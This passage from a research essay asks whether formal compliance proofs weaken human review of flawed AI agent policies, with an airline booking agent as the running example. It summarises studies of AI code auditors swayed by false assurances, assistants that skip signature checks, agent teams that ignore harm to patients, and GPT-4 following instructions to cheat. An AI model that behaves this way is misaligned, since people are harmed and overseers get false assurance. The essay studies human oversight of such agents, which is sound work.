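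The tally is rough, and one study appears twice in the list of nine. The experts also differed from the online workers in knowledge, motivation and type of task, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these reduced the bias. Ziadeh and Knoche think lack of incentive explains much of the bias. A bonus failed to reduce it in Beck and colleagues' experiment, which is some evidence against that explanation, but the bonus was only £0.75 and most people had no chance of winning it.

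Professional pilots are an exception. Aviation Today reports that pilots on a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco received a false message that an engine was on fire. The organisers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they said such a message wasn't sufficient by itself. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

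These pilots were experts doing familiar work, but they had to act quickly, and someone reviewing a fare policy usually doesn't. A fares manager who has time probably resembles the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's review more than the pilots. The finding is less reassuring for an outside auditor or board member who receives the same proof but knows little about fares.

People also rely less on automation when they can check it easily. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running AI programming tools, reports that participants in experiments engaged more when verification took less effort or when they were more aware of the consequences of an error. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance if checking its answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

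Anyone with the right software can rerun a proof checker in moments, but judging whether the basic economy rule serves its purpose requires thinking about sequences of actions and what the airline wants. Reviewers might therefore check a compliance proof carefully and neglect the policy.

### Whether a proof frees attention for the policy

Proofs could also increase scrutiny of the policy. Reviewers have limited time, and checking compliance by hand takes much of it. Bhargavan's remark that verification lets reviewers concentrate on the unverified parts applies to agents too. If a sound check covers the airline's cancellation rule, a reviewer could spend the time saved asking whether the rule makes sense.

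Some of the software cases fit this argument. The person who tested lean-zip found two bugs, both in parts that the theorems didn't cover, and Symbolic Software looked for errors in Cryspen's specifications as well as its code. But these were specialists who had set out to find faults, so their work doesn't show how an ordinary reviewer uses the time a proof saves.

The experiments offer little evidence that people redirect the attention they save to other work. In Skitka's simulator, the aid took over much of the work of watching for events, yet the students who had it were no better at following the target with the joystick. Cymek describes a similar result from an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant. People who could see a reliable partner's quality ratings did much less checking themselves, but put no more effort into another task that they alone were responsible for. Participants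 in both experiments had no instructions to use their spare attention elsewhere, so a well-organised team might still be able to do so.

A rough calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose a reviewer spends an hour on a batch of bookings, 40 minutes checking compliance and 20 minutes thinking about the policy, and has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw in those 20 minutes. Suppose also that every further 20 minutes of equally attentive work halves the chance of missing it. If *t* is the number of minutes spent on the policy and *a* is the level of attention, where 1 means no loss, then

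chance of missing the flaw = 0.5^(*a* × *t* / 20)

The experiments give two possible values for *a*. In the circuit-board study, the proportion of defects missed rose from about 15% to 34%. The same kind of formula gives this increase if attention falls to 0.58 of its normal level (0.154^0.58 ≈ 0.34). In the simulator, the proportion missed rose from 3% to 41%, which corresponds to 0.26. The table shows the chance that the reviewer finds the flaw.

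| Time spent on the policy | No loss of attention | Loss as in the circuit-board study | Loss as in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, because the company cuts the review short | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| 60 minutes, because the reviewer uses all the time saved | 88% | 70% | 41% |

If the reviewer spends the full hour on the policy, a loss of attention like that in the circuit-board study leaves the airline better off than before, while a loss like that in the simulator leaves it worse off. If the airline uses the saved time to shorten the review instead, any loss of attention leaves it worse off. The formula is surely too simple, since some people could study a policy all day without seeing the flaw, but it shows that how the airline uses the saved time may matter as much as how much attention the reviewer loses.

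The calculation also leaves out discoveries that reviewers make while looking for something else. A reviewer checking Rossi's booking for broken rules will see that he bought basic economy and flew on a different plane, so the check also unintentionally tests the policy. If a proof makes reading the records unnecessary, the airline loses these discoveries, and rereading the policy document may not replace them.

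### AI reviewers

A company could also give the review to a language model. Liu and Gao tested whether models that audit code for security flaws verify the information they receive from other software. They used a vulnerable and a repaired version of each function (a short section of a program). With each function, the model received notes from static analysis, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The model could detect any false note by reading the function. One false assurance was that line 12 checked a value, when it only returned an error code.

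DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because they prompted the model to look for the check, which it found. Two of the first four model configurations were not misled by assurances, but both tended to call most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

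To allow for such tendencies, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved the model's verdicts towards its own claim:

*A* = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)]

The first bracket uses vulnerable functions and the second uses repaired ones. A positive *A* means assurances sway the model more than alarms do. Across seven further models, *A* averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24), and false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 percentage points in four of the seven. The tests covered only isolated C and C++ functions, and the seven models ran without extended reasoning.

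A compliance proof is also an assurance, so it may be the kind of evidence that models accept without checking. But the assurance is true, and true notes did no harm in the main study. Showing two of the models every true note raised their accuracy by only about two points.

In a small preliminary test with less reassuring results, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to audit 30 pairs of functions step by step, and it judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When they presented true facts about the code as a checklist of conditions to work through, it got both right in only five or six pairs, because it called more functions safe after completing the list. A compliance proof has much the same form, a list of conditions that are all satisfied. The test is too small to be strong evidence, but its result resembles the mistake one would expect from a reviewer who sees that every rule passed and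 concludes that the outcome must be fine.

An AI reviewer may also fail to check whether the proof is genuine. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, asked AI assistants to install six pieces of research software. Shan added evidence of origin to some copies, such as a digital signature or a signed statement of how the software was built. Before deciding whether to install, the assistants opened any of this evidence in only eight of the 1,344 trials that included it. They never opened anything comparable in the 384 trials with unmodified copies.

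In those eight trials, the assistant only opened a file. No assistant ran a command to verify a signature or attestation in any of the 2,114 completed trials, so none noticed that some signatures came from the wrong issuer. More capable models did no better. Assistants opened a file in only one of the 194 trials with Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.6. Adding a step that asked for approval before each command didn't help either, though the approval was automatic and no person was involved.

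Shan's results don't show that evidence of origin lowers scrutiny, because the assistants without this evidence did no checking in the first place. The assistants were also told to install software, not to audit it, and might have behaved differently if asked directly to verify the signature. The danger for compliance proofs is that a company feeds a model signed attestations and assumes the model checks them, in which case a forged attestation could work as well as a real one.

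### How far the findings carry over

The robot and the cockpit aid failed at the tasks they were designed for, whereas a sound compliance proof correctly shows that the agent followed the policy but doesn't show whether the policy is flawed. A reviewer who understands this has no reason to rely on the proof instead of checking the policy for flaws.

How far the experiments apply therefore depends on what the reviewer thinks the proof covers. If the reviewer takes "compliant" to mean that the booking is fine, the proof has the same role as the robot's marks, and the circuit-board result seems a fair guide. The effect may even be larger than in that experiment, because a proof that is never wrong within its scope gives reviewers no failures to make them suspicious. If the reviewer knows that nobody has checked the policy, the proof could have almost no effect on scrutiny, or it could help by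 directing attention to the policy.

This allows a guess at the size of the effect. In the password manager pilot, three out of ten people thought the guarantee covered everything. In the two experiments with an unaided comparison group, detection fell by 19 and 38 percentage points. If 30% of reviewers misread a compliance proof and their detection falls by that much, while the rest are unaffected, the average reviewer's chance of finding a flaw in the policy falls by about 6 to 11 points. But the 95% confidence interval for three out of ten runs from about 11% to 60%, which widens the range to between 2 and 23 points, and that doesn't allow for the differences between circuit boards and airline policies.

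Organisations will also differ from the average. An organisation might see no loss if it gives its proofs to fares experts, tells them what the proofs leave out and keeps the length of the review unchanged. The result would probably be closer to the circuit-board one if it puts a green tick beside each booking and sends the files to a busy clerk. There is also no good evidence about what happens over months, because the longest of these experiments lasted a few hours at most. A reviewer in a real company might see thousands of valid proofs before the first one that involves a bad policy.

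The proof can do less damage where reviewers would rarely have found the flaw anyway, as with the missing constraint in Zcash's Orchard circuit.

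## Running a review that still examines the policy

A company worried about careless reviewers could require a person to approve every policy before an agent uses it. Governments have tried the same remedy for algorithms that advise on bail, benefits and child protection. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for such oversight, and argued that most of the oversight doesn't work.

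A law against "solely" automated decisions invites rubber-stamping because anyone can satisfy it by clicking "approve." Other policies require discretion or "meaningful" oversight, but Green cites evidence that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases and that explanations can increase their trust in bad advice. London police, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. In Green's view, requiring human oversight makes matters worse because it reassures everyone. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm, point to the person checking it, and leave that person to answer for the harm.

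One reply is that Green is criticizing oversight in which a person judges a single output as the algorithm produces it. Green would replace this with institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. Reviewing an agent's policy is closer to that proposal than to checking bookings one by one. But a reviewer can approve a policy as thoughtlessly as a booking. A second reply, from Lumbroso (2026) in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, is that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. For Lumbroso, the failure is approving something when nobody could retrieve the reasons for it. A company can use this to decide what to record, but keeping records doesn't ensure that reviewers think about what they approve.

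Green's demand for evidence still applies despite both replies. A company that relies on reviewers should be able to show that they find flaws, and it can improve their chances by arranging the review as follows.

1. A policy reviewer reads the rules, the forbidden outcomes and some sample cases, and records a verdict without seeing any compliance results.
2. Someone else checks the compliance proofs, and one named person answers for the combined result.
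3. The report lists what nobody has proved beside what the proofs establish.
4. Approval of the policy lapses on a set date.
5. Every harmful outcome of a compliant action counts as evidence against the policy.

### Deciding before seeing the proof

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think before accepting advice, for example by asking them to commit to an answer before they see a computer's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it on 199 people recruited online, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the ordinary designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

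When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing ones. They found the right ingredient 8% and 27% of the time, respectively. So forcing helped, but people still did worse than those with no AI, who found it 49% of the time. Over all the questions, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference. The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment isn't evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

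Participants handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The average dislike was mild. When asked whether they would like to use the system often, they rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 and the ordinary ones 3.78, not a significant difference, though they found the forcing designs more complex. People who enjoy effortful thinking showed a clearer dislike and also gained the most. A company may therefore find that its best reviewers ask to skip the step.

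A reviewer who judges a policy before seeing the proofs may still abandon a correct verdict afterwards. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had 150 people read witness statements and judge whether a defendant was guilty. In one case the AI contradicted the statements. Of those who judged before seeing its verdict, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged afterwards. The people who had decided first then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. At that point only 43.2% of them were right, against 34.2% of the other group at the same step, and the difference was no longer significant. A second experiment with 260 people and nine cases again found that people judged less accurately after seeing wrong advice. A policy reviewer's first verdict should therefore stay on file. The reviewer can add concerns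 after seeing the proofs, but withdrawing one should require a written reason.

Experts may hold to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of dogs with an AI's help. Those who saw its output from the start agreed with 71% of the problems it flagged, while those who first made a provisional diagnosis agreed with 65%. The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 judgements after seeing the AI's. They took no longer on average, but found the AI useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. With so few participants, the differences in agreement and usefulness are not firmly established.

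Later findings on cognitive forcing are mixed. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists forcing and second opinions among the methods with positive effects. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people made better decisions if forced to pause over advice when their trust was high, which is encouraging because people are likely to trust a proof. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias. *Who Does What?* cites work suggesting that forcing can make automation bias worse.

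*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) used the task most like reviewing a policy. The study showed 214 people an AI's plan for each of five writing tasks, along with a draft that followed the plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps). One group first answered questions about what the plan assumed, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

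The group questioning assumptions accepted flawed plans least often, but the difference was significant only against the group imagining changes, not against the control group. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for people's traits and the task, the group questioning assumptions gave less accurate feedback than the control group (odds ratio 0.45). These two results are hard to reconcile, so a company shouldn't count on a list of thoughtful questions to fix its review.

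The case for hiding compliance results rests only partly on these experiments. Their participants did worse by deciding before they saw the AI's advice, because the AI was usually right. In the two cases where Agudo and colleagues' AI gave correct advice, 63.2% of people who had seen it got both verdicts right, compared with 35.1% of those who had not. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on correct advice as well as wrong advice. But a compliance result isn't advice about whether the policy is right, so a policy reviewer who can't see it loses very little. The harder problem is that everyone at the airline may already know that the agent's bookings come with proofs, so the best time for the first review is before the agent starts work, when there are no results to hide.

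### Separate reviewers and one person in charge

Having different people review policy and compliance protects the policy reviewer's judgement. It also protects their time, because checking proofs can't take up their whole hour. In Cymek's mammography experiments, hiding the first inspector's marks kept up the second inspector's effort, which is another reason to separate the two reviews.

Splitting the review risks what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The person checking proofs may assume that the policy reviewer has thought about where passengers end up, while the policy reviewer assumes that somebody is watching the bookings. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in teams of AI agents.

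In the main test, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to at most $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the two targets. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents.

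With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. There were also gaps on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, but Mythos Preview's was the smallest, at 3 points. Strong results from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore did not reliably predict how a team would behave.

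Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to close the gap. They added a group chat. They also had each agent's work approved by a partner, by the other coders or by the manager, with and without telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these worked reliably. Appointing one agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any part of it, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement was a safety lead plus a document in which the manager set out what safety required before dividing up the work.

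A statistical analysis suggests why. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. The difference fell to about 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. The same adjustment shrank the safety lead's benefit but barely changed the document's, so the document probably worked by making each agent more cautious. On the news task, these behaviours were much more weakly linked to the gap between single agents and teams.

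All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model read the transcripts and labelled their behaviour. The results apply most directly to a company that uses a team of AI reviewers. They are only suggestive for people, although the idea of diffused responsibility came from research on people. Even if the airline holds a meeting where everyone comments on everyone else's work, it should still name one reviewer who answers for what happens to passengers, give that person the list of forbidden outcomes, and let them block the policy's approval.

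### What the report on a proof should say

A report that says only "compliant" invites the reader to fill in the rest. For Ivan Rossi's booking, it could say this instead:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| A passenger who bought basic economy should be able to change flights by upgrading | Nobody has decided |
| The formula expresses the written rule | A person compared them; not proved |
| The booking records were accurate | Assumed |
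| Each call satisfied the formula | Proved |

The open question comes at the top because a busy reader may stop after one line.

According to *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law tells members who write reports for courts to separate what they have verified from what they haven't. Lumbroso recommends a similar rule for AI agents: every report on completed work must name what the agent did not verify.

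Software can produce some of these labels. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, built a system that requires an agent to state what each action is for, what it will affect and how risky it is. The system checks these statements against records that the agent can't alter. It blocks the action if it finds a clear contradiction, and sends it to a person if information is missing or uncertain. The agent's summary of its purpose stays in the record as a comment that can't authorise anything. The system gave the specified answer in all 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote, but they didn't test whether people reading its records understood them.

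It is unclear whether labels change what readers do. One of Buçinca and colleagues' ordinary designs told people the AI's confidence level whenever the AI was unsure, which made no significant difference. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* also lists showing an AI's uncertainty as having no effect. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites a finding that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording.

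Labels may work better if they give the reader something to check. Lumbroso summarises research in which explanations made people rely more on answers whether they were right or wrong, while checkable sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. So the top line of Rossi's report should link to his original and final flights. A reader can compare two flight numbers in seconds, and the comparison raises the question of whether the policy is sound, which the proof doesn't settle.

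The report also shouldn't omit information to make readers work harder. In two experiments with 264 and 210 people, *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations did better.

### Letting approval lapse

A policy can become wrong without anyone editing it. The airline might start selling a new kind of ticket, or replace its model with one that is better at finding loopholes. If approval has an end date, somebody has to defend the policy to keep it in force. Otherwise it stays in force until somebody objects, and continued valid proofs give nobody a reason to object.

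The argument for expiry rests on reasoning and arithmetic, since none of the experiments above tested it. Suppose reviews take place every *T* months, a flaw appears at a random time between two of them, and each review has an independent chance *p* of finding it. The flaw waits half an interval on average for its first review, and one more interval for every review that misses it. Its expected life is then

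*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p* = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

With yearly reviews and a 60% chance of detection, a flaw lasts 14 months on average. If proofs lower the chance to 45%, it lasts almost 21 months, and the airline would have to review the policy about every eight months to bring the average back to 14. The formula underestimates these times, because a reviewer who missed a flaw last year is likely to miss it again. The airline should therefore change reviewers at renewal and withhold last year's verdict from the new reviewer until they have recorded their own.

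Reviewers can rubber-stamp a renewal as easily as an initial approval. Lumbroso's convention for recording decisions offers some protection. Each entry gives the options, the recommendation, the reasons, the level of confidence and a falsifier, a condition that would overturn the decision. For the basic economy rule, the falsifier might be "more than 20 basic economy passengers a month end up on different flights at their own request". Anyone can count those passengers, and approval lapses early if there are more than 20 in a month. Lumbroso supports the convention with examples from personal projects, not controlled tests.

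The company must also decide what happens when approval lapses. Switching the agent off could strand passengers, and an automatic extension would make the date meaningless. Passing the affected requests to staff until the review is complete avoids both problems.

### Counting harm from compliant actions

When a passenger or a department complains, an investigator will naturally ask whether the agent broke a rule. If the proof shows that it didn't, the investigator may close the case. The procedure should instead send every harmful outcome with a valid proof of compliance to the policy reviewer.

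People who notice harm may still fail to act on it. In the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues looked for agents that saw patients come to harm and then ignored it, explained it away or left it to another agent. They found that teams were less likely than single agents to attempt a fix. People at an airline could make similar excuses, such as that Rossi paid for his upgrade. Someone other than the policy's author should therefore decide whether an outcome was harmful, and the file should include the author's explanation alongside that decision.

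Not every entry shows that the policy is bad. Any refund rule will turn away some deserving customers, and the airline may accept that to prevent fraud. It should write down beforehand which harms it accepts and how many, so that reviewers can tell when the count exceeds that limit.

Keeping the cases together matters because some faults are visible only across many of them. Lumbroso describes a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges given the same risk scores departed from them differently depending on the defendant's race. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern emerged only when economists analysed many cases together.

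Complaints will miss harms that nobody notices or minds. For example, a passenger who got a cheap flight change won't complain. The reviewer should therefore also read a random sample of compliant bookings. If a sample of *n* bookings contains no harmful outcomes, the true rate is probably below 3/*n* (a 95% upper limit). After 300 clean bookings, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or 1,000 cases a year at an airline whose agent handles 100,000 bookings a year.

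### Measuring the effect with planted flaws

A company can run the experiment outlined earlier on its own reviewers, randomly showing or withholding the compliance proof. It plants one known flaw in most of the test policies, such as a missing constraint or the wrong amount of compensation. The proofs must be genuine, so someone has to formalise each flawed policy and run an agent that obeys it.

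Reviewers should write down their concerns in their own words, as they did for Ghosh and colleagues. People who don't know which reviews included a proof then compare the comments with the list of planted flaws. Some policies should have no planted flaw, because a reviewer who objects to everything would otherwise score 100%. Each flaw should appear equally often with and without a proof. Ghosh and colleagues gave each task a different type of error, so they couldn't tell whether the type of error made a difference.

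The number of reviews depends on the size of the effect. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates without and with the proof, and *p̄* is their average, each group needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power (the chance of detecting a real difference). For rates of 60% and 45%, the bracket is 1.384 + 0.588 = 1.972. Its square is 3.888, and dividing by 0.15² gives 172.8, so each group needs 173 reviews of flawed policies. Smaller effects need many more:

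| Detection without the proof | Detection with the proof | Reviews per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45% | 173 |
| 60% | 49% | 321 |
| 60% | 54% | 1,068 |

The lower two rows correspond to the drops of 11 and 6 points estimated earlier for an average reviewer. A company that runs 173 reviews per group and finds no significant difference can't conclude that proofs are harmless, because its estimate will be uncertain by about 10 points either way. Studies of experts often face this limit. *Who Goes First?* reports an estimated power of only about 60%, even under favourable assumptions.

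The formula also assumes that reviews are independent. If each reviewer stays in one group and handles ten flawed policies, the verdicts from any one reviewer will resemble one another. A correlation of 0.1 among them raises the required number by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to 329 reviews per group. Giving every reviewer some policies with proofs and some without largely avoids this problem, because a skilled reviewer then raises both detection rates. But reviewers who see both kinds may guess what is being tested.

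The greatest threat to the test is that reviewers will expect planted flaws. They may then search every policy hard, with or without a proof, and the two groups will look alike even if proofs make people careless in ordinary work. Experiments that plant many errors are vulnerable to this problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which radiologists read mammograms with a supposed AI that was right for the first 10 and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The first 10 were meant to build trust. A test of compliance proofs should also start by building trust, but few real policies would be wrong as often as this AI was.

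The rarer the flaws, the more reviews a test needs. If one policy in ten is flawed, each group must complete 1,730 reviews to include 173 of flawed policies, which is more than most companies will ever carry out. A company could use single clauses instead of whole policies, or share a test with others in its industry. It should also tell reviewers at the start of the year that some material will contain planted flaws, without saying which. This is fairer to them and raises vigilance equally in both groups, so any remaining difference is probably smaller than the effect in normal work.

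Other mistakes are easier to avoid:

- If reviewers without a proof have to check compliance by hand, they have less time for the policy, and the test measures workload as well as trust. Both groups should have the same time and the same task.
- If a missing proof looks like a warning, reviewers without one will search harder. They should hear that a colleague is handling compliance.
- If a flaw is unlike anything that happens in practice, the detection rate means little. The file of harmful outcomes from compliant actions is a good source of realistic ones.
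- If managers use the results to rank individual reviewers, reviewers will protect themselves by objecting to everything.

A third group can test the remedy by recording its verdict before seeing the proof. If it finds as many flaws as the group without proofs, and keeps its objections after seeing the proofs, the company has the kind of evidence Green asks for. Whoever runs the test must list every planted flaw and remove each one before the policy reaches a live agent, especially those the reviewers approved.

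## Who people blame when the agent followed its rules

Even a careful review will miss some flawed policies, and they will harm people. Suppose a delay leaves a passenger at the airport overnight, and the passenger complains. The agent refuses compensation because the simulated airline's delay clause allows it only for passengers who also ask to change or cancel their booking, and this passenger didn't. A valid compliance proof shows that the agent followed the clause. The passenger could blame the agent, the clerk who closed the complaint, the fares department that wrote the clause, or the airline itself.

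People may not blame the fares department, even though the proof should logically direct blame there. Two searches of computer science preprints found no experiment in which people assigned blame after seeing a compliance proof, so this section relies on experiments that test parts of the question.

### Less blame for keeping to a rule

People seem to blame an agent less when it followed the rules, whether it is a human or a machine. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 people, who read about a human and a machine that acted independently and each contributed to a harm in automated driving, medicine or the military. Participants blamed agents that violated a norm more than agents that conformed to one, and this difference was no larger for humans than for machines. In the third study, blaming one agent more meant blaming the other less.

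If this pattern holds for the airline, a compliance proof should lower blame on the agent and raise it on someone else. In these stories, though, the other party was a second agent acting alongside the first, not whoever wrote the norm. Meier and colleagues varied whether an agent followed a norm, but not whether the norm was good.

Auditors are a closer parallel to a company that cites its compliance as a defense. In *Can Reporting Norms Create a Safe Harbor?*, Kadous and Mercer (2012) asked 749 mock jurors to judge auditors. The study varied how precise the accounting standard was, how aggressive the client's financial reports were, and whether the reports were in line with the rest of the industry.

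When the reports broke the precise standard, jurors found against the auditors less often under an imprecise standard than under the precise one, especially if the reports matched industry practice. When the reports were milder and met the precise standard, the precise standard protected the auditors better, but only if the reports were more aggressive than the industry norm. So meeting a precise standard protected auditors, as did following industry practice when the standard was imprecise. *The Effects of Critical Audit Matter Paragraphs and Accounting Standard Precision* (Gimbar, Hansen and Ozlanski, 2016) proposes that precise standards protect auditors because jurors think they leave auditors with less control over the result.

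A formal specification is about as precise as a rule can be, so an airline might hope for the same protection. But the airline wrote its own clause and could have changed it at any time, whereas auditors don't write accounting standards. Kadous and Mercer's experiment can't show whether jurors would notice that difference. Their result would apply better to an airline that adopted a standard policy from an industry body, because it could then claim the protection of a rule that was both precise and written by someone else.

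### Handing the work to a machine

An airline that runs an agent has delegated a task, and people may judge it by how they feel about delegation. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten picture puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person in one group and an algorithm in the second, and the researchers had matched the algorithm's accuracy to the participants'. A computer picked one answer at random, and the other participant earned extra money only if it was right.

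For each possible case, participants also stated how much they would add to or deduct from the pay of whoever had made this choice for them, up to €4 either way. The table shows the average amounts when the answer was wrong.

| Whose answer was wrong | Group with human delegates | Group with machine delegates |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker's own | €0.73 | €0.85 |
| The delegate's | €0.83 | €1.30 |
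| Difference | €0.10 (p = 0.559) | €0.44 (p = 0.041) |

All the averages are rewards, so "less punishment" means a bigger reward. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

The evidence for that comparison is weaker than it looks. A significant difference in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. The two effects differ by about €0.35. The published p-values imply standard errors of about €0.21 for the machine group and €0.17 for the human group, so that difference has a standard error of about €0.27 and a p-value of roughly 0.2. People who delegated to the machine also received €0.32 more than those who relied on themselves when the answer was right (p = 0.106). Participants may simply have mildly preferred using the machine, whatever the outcome.

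Participants also did not try to exploit the effect. In the machine group, 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, but the difference was not significant.

In the first two studies of *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), some participants wrote the machine's rules, whereas Feier and colleagues' participants only chose a machine. Every participant watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported, so anyone could profit by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways.

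| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants and the second had 801, with very similar results. Both measured honesty rather than blame, but they are relevant to how policy authors may behave when a machine carries out their rules. A dishonest participant in the rule-writing group might have told the machine to report a six whenever the roll was a two, and a proof that the machine followed its rules would still have been valid.

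The researchers hadn't expected honesty to fall in the rule-writing group, because writing "if two, report six" is as explicit as lying. They had expected honesty to fall more with vaguer instructions, which let people ask for profit without saying how to get it. On this evidence, requiring a formal specification might keep policy authors more honest than letting them give an agent a broad goal, even if nobody proves anything about the agent. That benefit could shrink if the formulas are so technical that nobody else reads them.

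Human workers also sometimes refuse bad instructions that a machine might follow. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* summarises later experiments in which people and GPT-4 received written instructions to cheat fully. In the die task, people complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a tax task, the rates were 26% and 61%. Newer models than GPT-4 may refuse more often, but runtime enforcement makes an agent follow its specification, including the unfair parts. A clerk might have ignored the wording of the delay clause and paid the passenger. If the airline removes that possibility, the people who write the clause bear more responsibility for its effects.

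### Where the agent's share of blame goes

An agent can't pay compensation, so any blame placed on it must be reassigned to someone who can pay before it helps the person harmed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied this reassignment in an experiment with 199 mock jurors in the United States. Each read two of four scenarios, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data, and divided the fault among the victim, the company deploying the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of those who passed the comprehension checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

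Three participants who had started with identical figures did this in different ways.

| Division of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant A afterwards | 10% | 55% | 35% | excluded |
| Participant B afterwards | 12% | 47% | 41% | excluded |
| Participant C afterwards | 25% | 30% | 45% | excluded |

Participant A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B increased everyone else's share in proportion. Participant C more than doubled the victim's share and reduced the company's. If a company should answer for everything its AI does, too much blame shifted to the victim or user in 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI. If proportional scaling is fair, the figure is 27%.

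Blame could shift to the stranded passenger in the same way. The clause required a request to change or cancel, so people could easily say the passenger should have made one. They might be more inclined to think so if they saw proof that the agent applied the clause correctly, although Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary whether the AI had followed any rules.

Their participants also tended to assign more fault to parties they thought had both a duty to prevent the harm and the ability to do so. A party that ranked above another on duty and ability received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against about 58% if the shares of fault had been shuffled at random. One participant applied this reasoning to the deleted data, writing that the AI could delete files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Another excused the company because it "wasn't directly involved in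 the deletion". A policy owner has both the duty and the ability, so appointing one publicly may help people blame the right party.

Blame also depends on how much a person specified. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts for money, varied who had chosen the goal and the means, and asked participants to rate blame from 0 to 100.

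| Who decided what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| The user chose the goal, and the AI chose the means | 50 | 74 |
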